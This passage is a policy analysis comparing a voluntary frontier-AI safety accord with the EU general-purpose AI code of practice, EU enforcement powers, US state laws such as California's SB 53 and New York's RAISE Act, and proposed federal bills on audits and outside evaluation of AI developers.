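The code is far more specific about theft than the accord. Each signatory must name the attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. The code doesn't use RAND's scale, but SL3 on that scale covers roughly the same attackers. If press reports are right that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, both companies may have trouble showing that they meet the code's goal. An appendix to the code lists ways to check the protections, including outside security reviews, frequent red-teaming and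 bug bounties.

Under the EU code, a company must protect a model's weights until it publishes them or securely deletes them. This closes a gap in the ETSI standard, whose provision on disposal doesn't mention weights. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are free to download, which is logical because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. The duty can therefore end quite soon, since the best open models are only some months behind the leaders. An auditor should still check old weights, because they may reveal valuable techniques.

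The code requires outside evaluators for the models themselves. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

A new flagship model should rarely qualify for the first exception, because the comparison depends partly on benchmark scores and the company presumably built the model to score higher. The second exception could matter more, because few people have the right skills and those who do may be busy at another developer. Under the code, developers should make a real effort to search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, so one that starts looking a week before release can't reasonably blame the shortage.

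Under the accord, outsiders examine whether a company's controls work, while under the code they mainly test the model. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets each company decide who gives the board assurance about its risk management, and doesn't require an outside body. The EU has therefore made outside examination compulsory for signatories where the results go out of date fastest, since models change more quickly than a company's controls. Following both documents would give a company a much more complete examination than following only one.

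### How the EU enforces its rules

The Commission's powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists them by article. The AI Office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Under Article 92, the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A developer that has hired a lenient evaluator may therefore face a second one it didn't choose, which gives it some reason to hire a good one first.

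Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a large developer even more.

The AI Office has begun by requesting information from developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, found the supervisors very cooperative before that date. The AI Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who might report something a developer left out of its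 framework.

The Hugging Face break-in happened a few weeks before these powers took effect. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, who guided the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. According to BCLP, the Act requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two. These deadlines might not have applied to OpenAI's unreleased research model, because the Act's duties concern models on the EU market. The code covers development before release, but a company could argue that a model it never intended to sell is not covered.

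### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights and how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. Their reports on new models must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

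A company could comply by stating that no outsider was involved. An early version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about its risks. This gives the published framework some force, but it may also encourage companies to promise less in it.

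New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to the Californian model, but it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Its sponsors also initially proposed requiring a yearly outside audit, but dropped it. The new office might be well placed to supervise red-team exercises like those for European banks, but the law doesn't require any.

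Illinois may go further, since its law's reference to auditing standards would make little sense unless legislators expected somebody to carry out audits.

A developer can use one document for both California and Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how to write one that draws on both the EU code and SB 53, with a section on independent external assessors. A developer that adopted it would go beyond what California requires.

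### Federal bills

Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to undergo audits. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal safety legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological change had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete.

The proposals that do exist differ widely:

- The **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act**, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. A developer that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This is a duty to undergo government testing, and the developer wouldn't have to hire an independent auditor.
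- The White House's own legislative framework would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). If Congress enacted it as it stands, California's reporting duties might disappear without a federal body to replace them.
- A confidential **draft from Anthropic**, which Politico published in October, provides for outside evaluators but wouldn't require them to hold a licence, The Next Web reports. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

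Like the accord, Anthropic's draft requires no licence or other test of competence, so a developer could choose an evaluator who knows very little. The draft also sets a very high threshold for blocking a model over security problems. If an auditor found that any of 400 employees could copy the weights, that would be a serious weakness, but it would be hard to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. A regulator would need a milder power, such as ordering the company to cut that number to 50 within a month. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part because the wording wasn't precise enough.

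### The case for voluntary rules

One argument for the accord is its speed. The companies signed in September and agreed to have auditors by the end of December, whereas the EU could not fine developers of general-purpose models until two years after the AI Act entered into force. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Trump argued for the accord on the grounds that the models are so complex that outsiders would find them very hard to inspect.

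Trump's argument is weak, since outside investigators from METR needed only six days at OpenAI to learn a good deal about what the company's agents had done. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* makes a better argument, that legislators don't yet know which rules work and a bad rule can do lasting damage. His example is the American law on environmental reviews, under which a full review can take more than four or five years and delay the clean energy projects that environmentalists want. If companies try a practice voluntarily first, legislators can see whether it works before they make it compulsory.

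Competition is the main difficulty with relying on voluntary rules for long. Anthropic dropped some of its security commitments partly because its rivals hadn't made the same ones, and signatories could drop the accord's commitments too if an auditor delayed one company's release but not a competitor's. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Even some signatories treat the accord as provisional. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", and the accord itself states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law. Trump is also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety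 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Wildeford's argument also depends on legislators being able to see the audit results, which the accord doesn't require the companies to publish. If all six companies announce in January only that they have hired an auditor, Congress will learn almost nothing about whether audits work. If each company also published its auditor's name, the scope, the fee, the number of serious findings and the time it took to fix each one, legislators could see which audits were worth copying.
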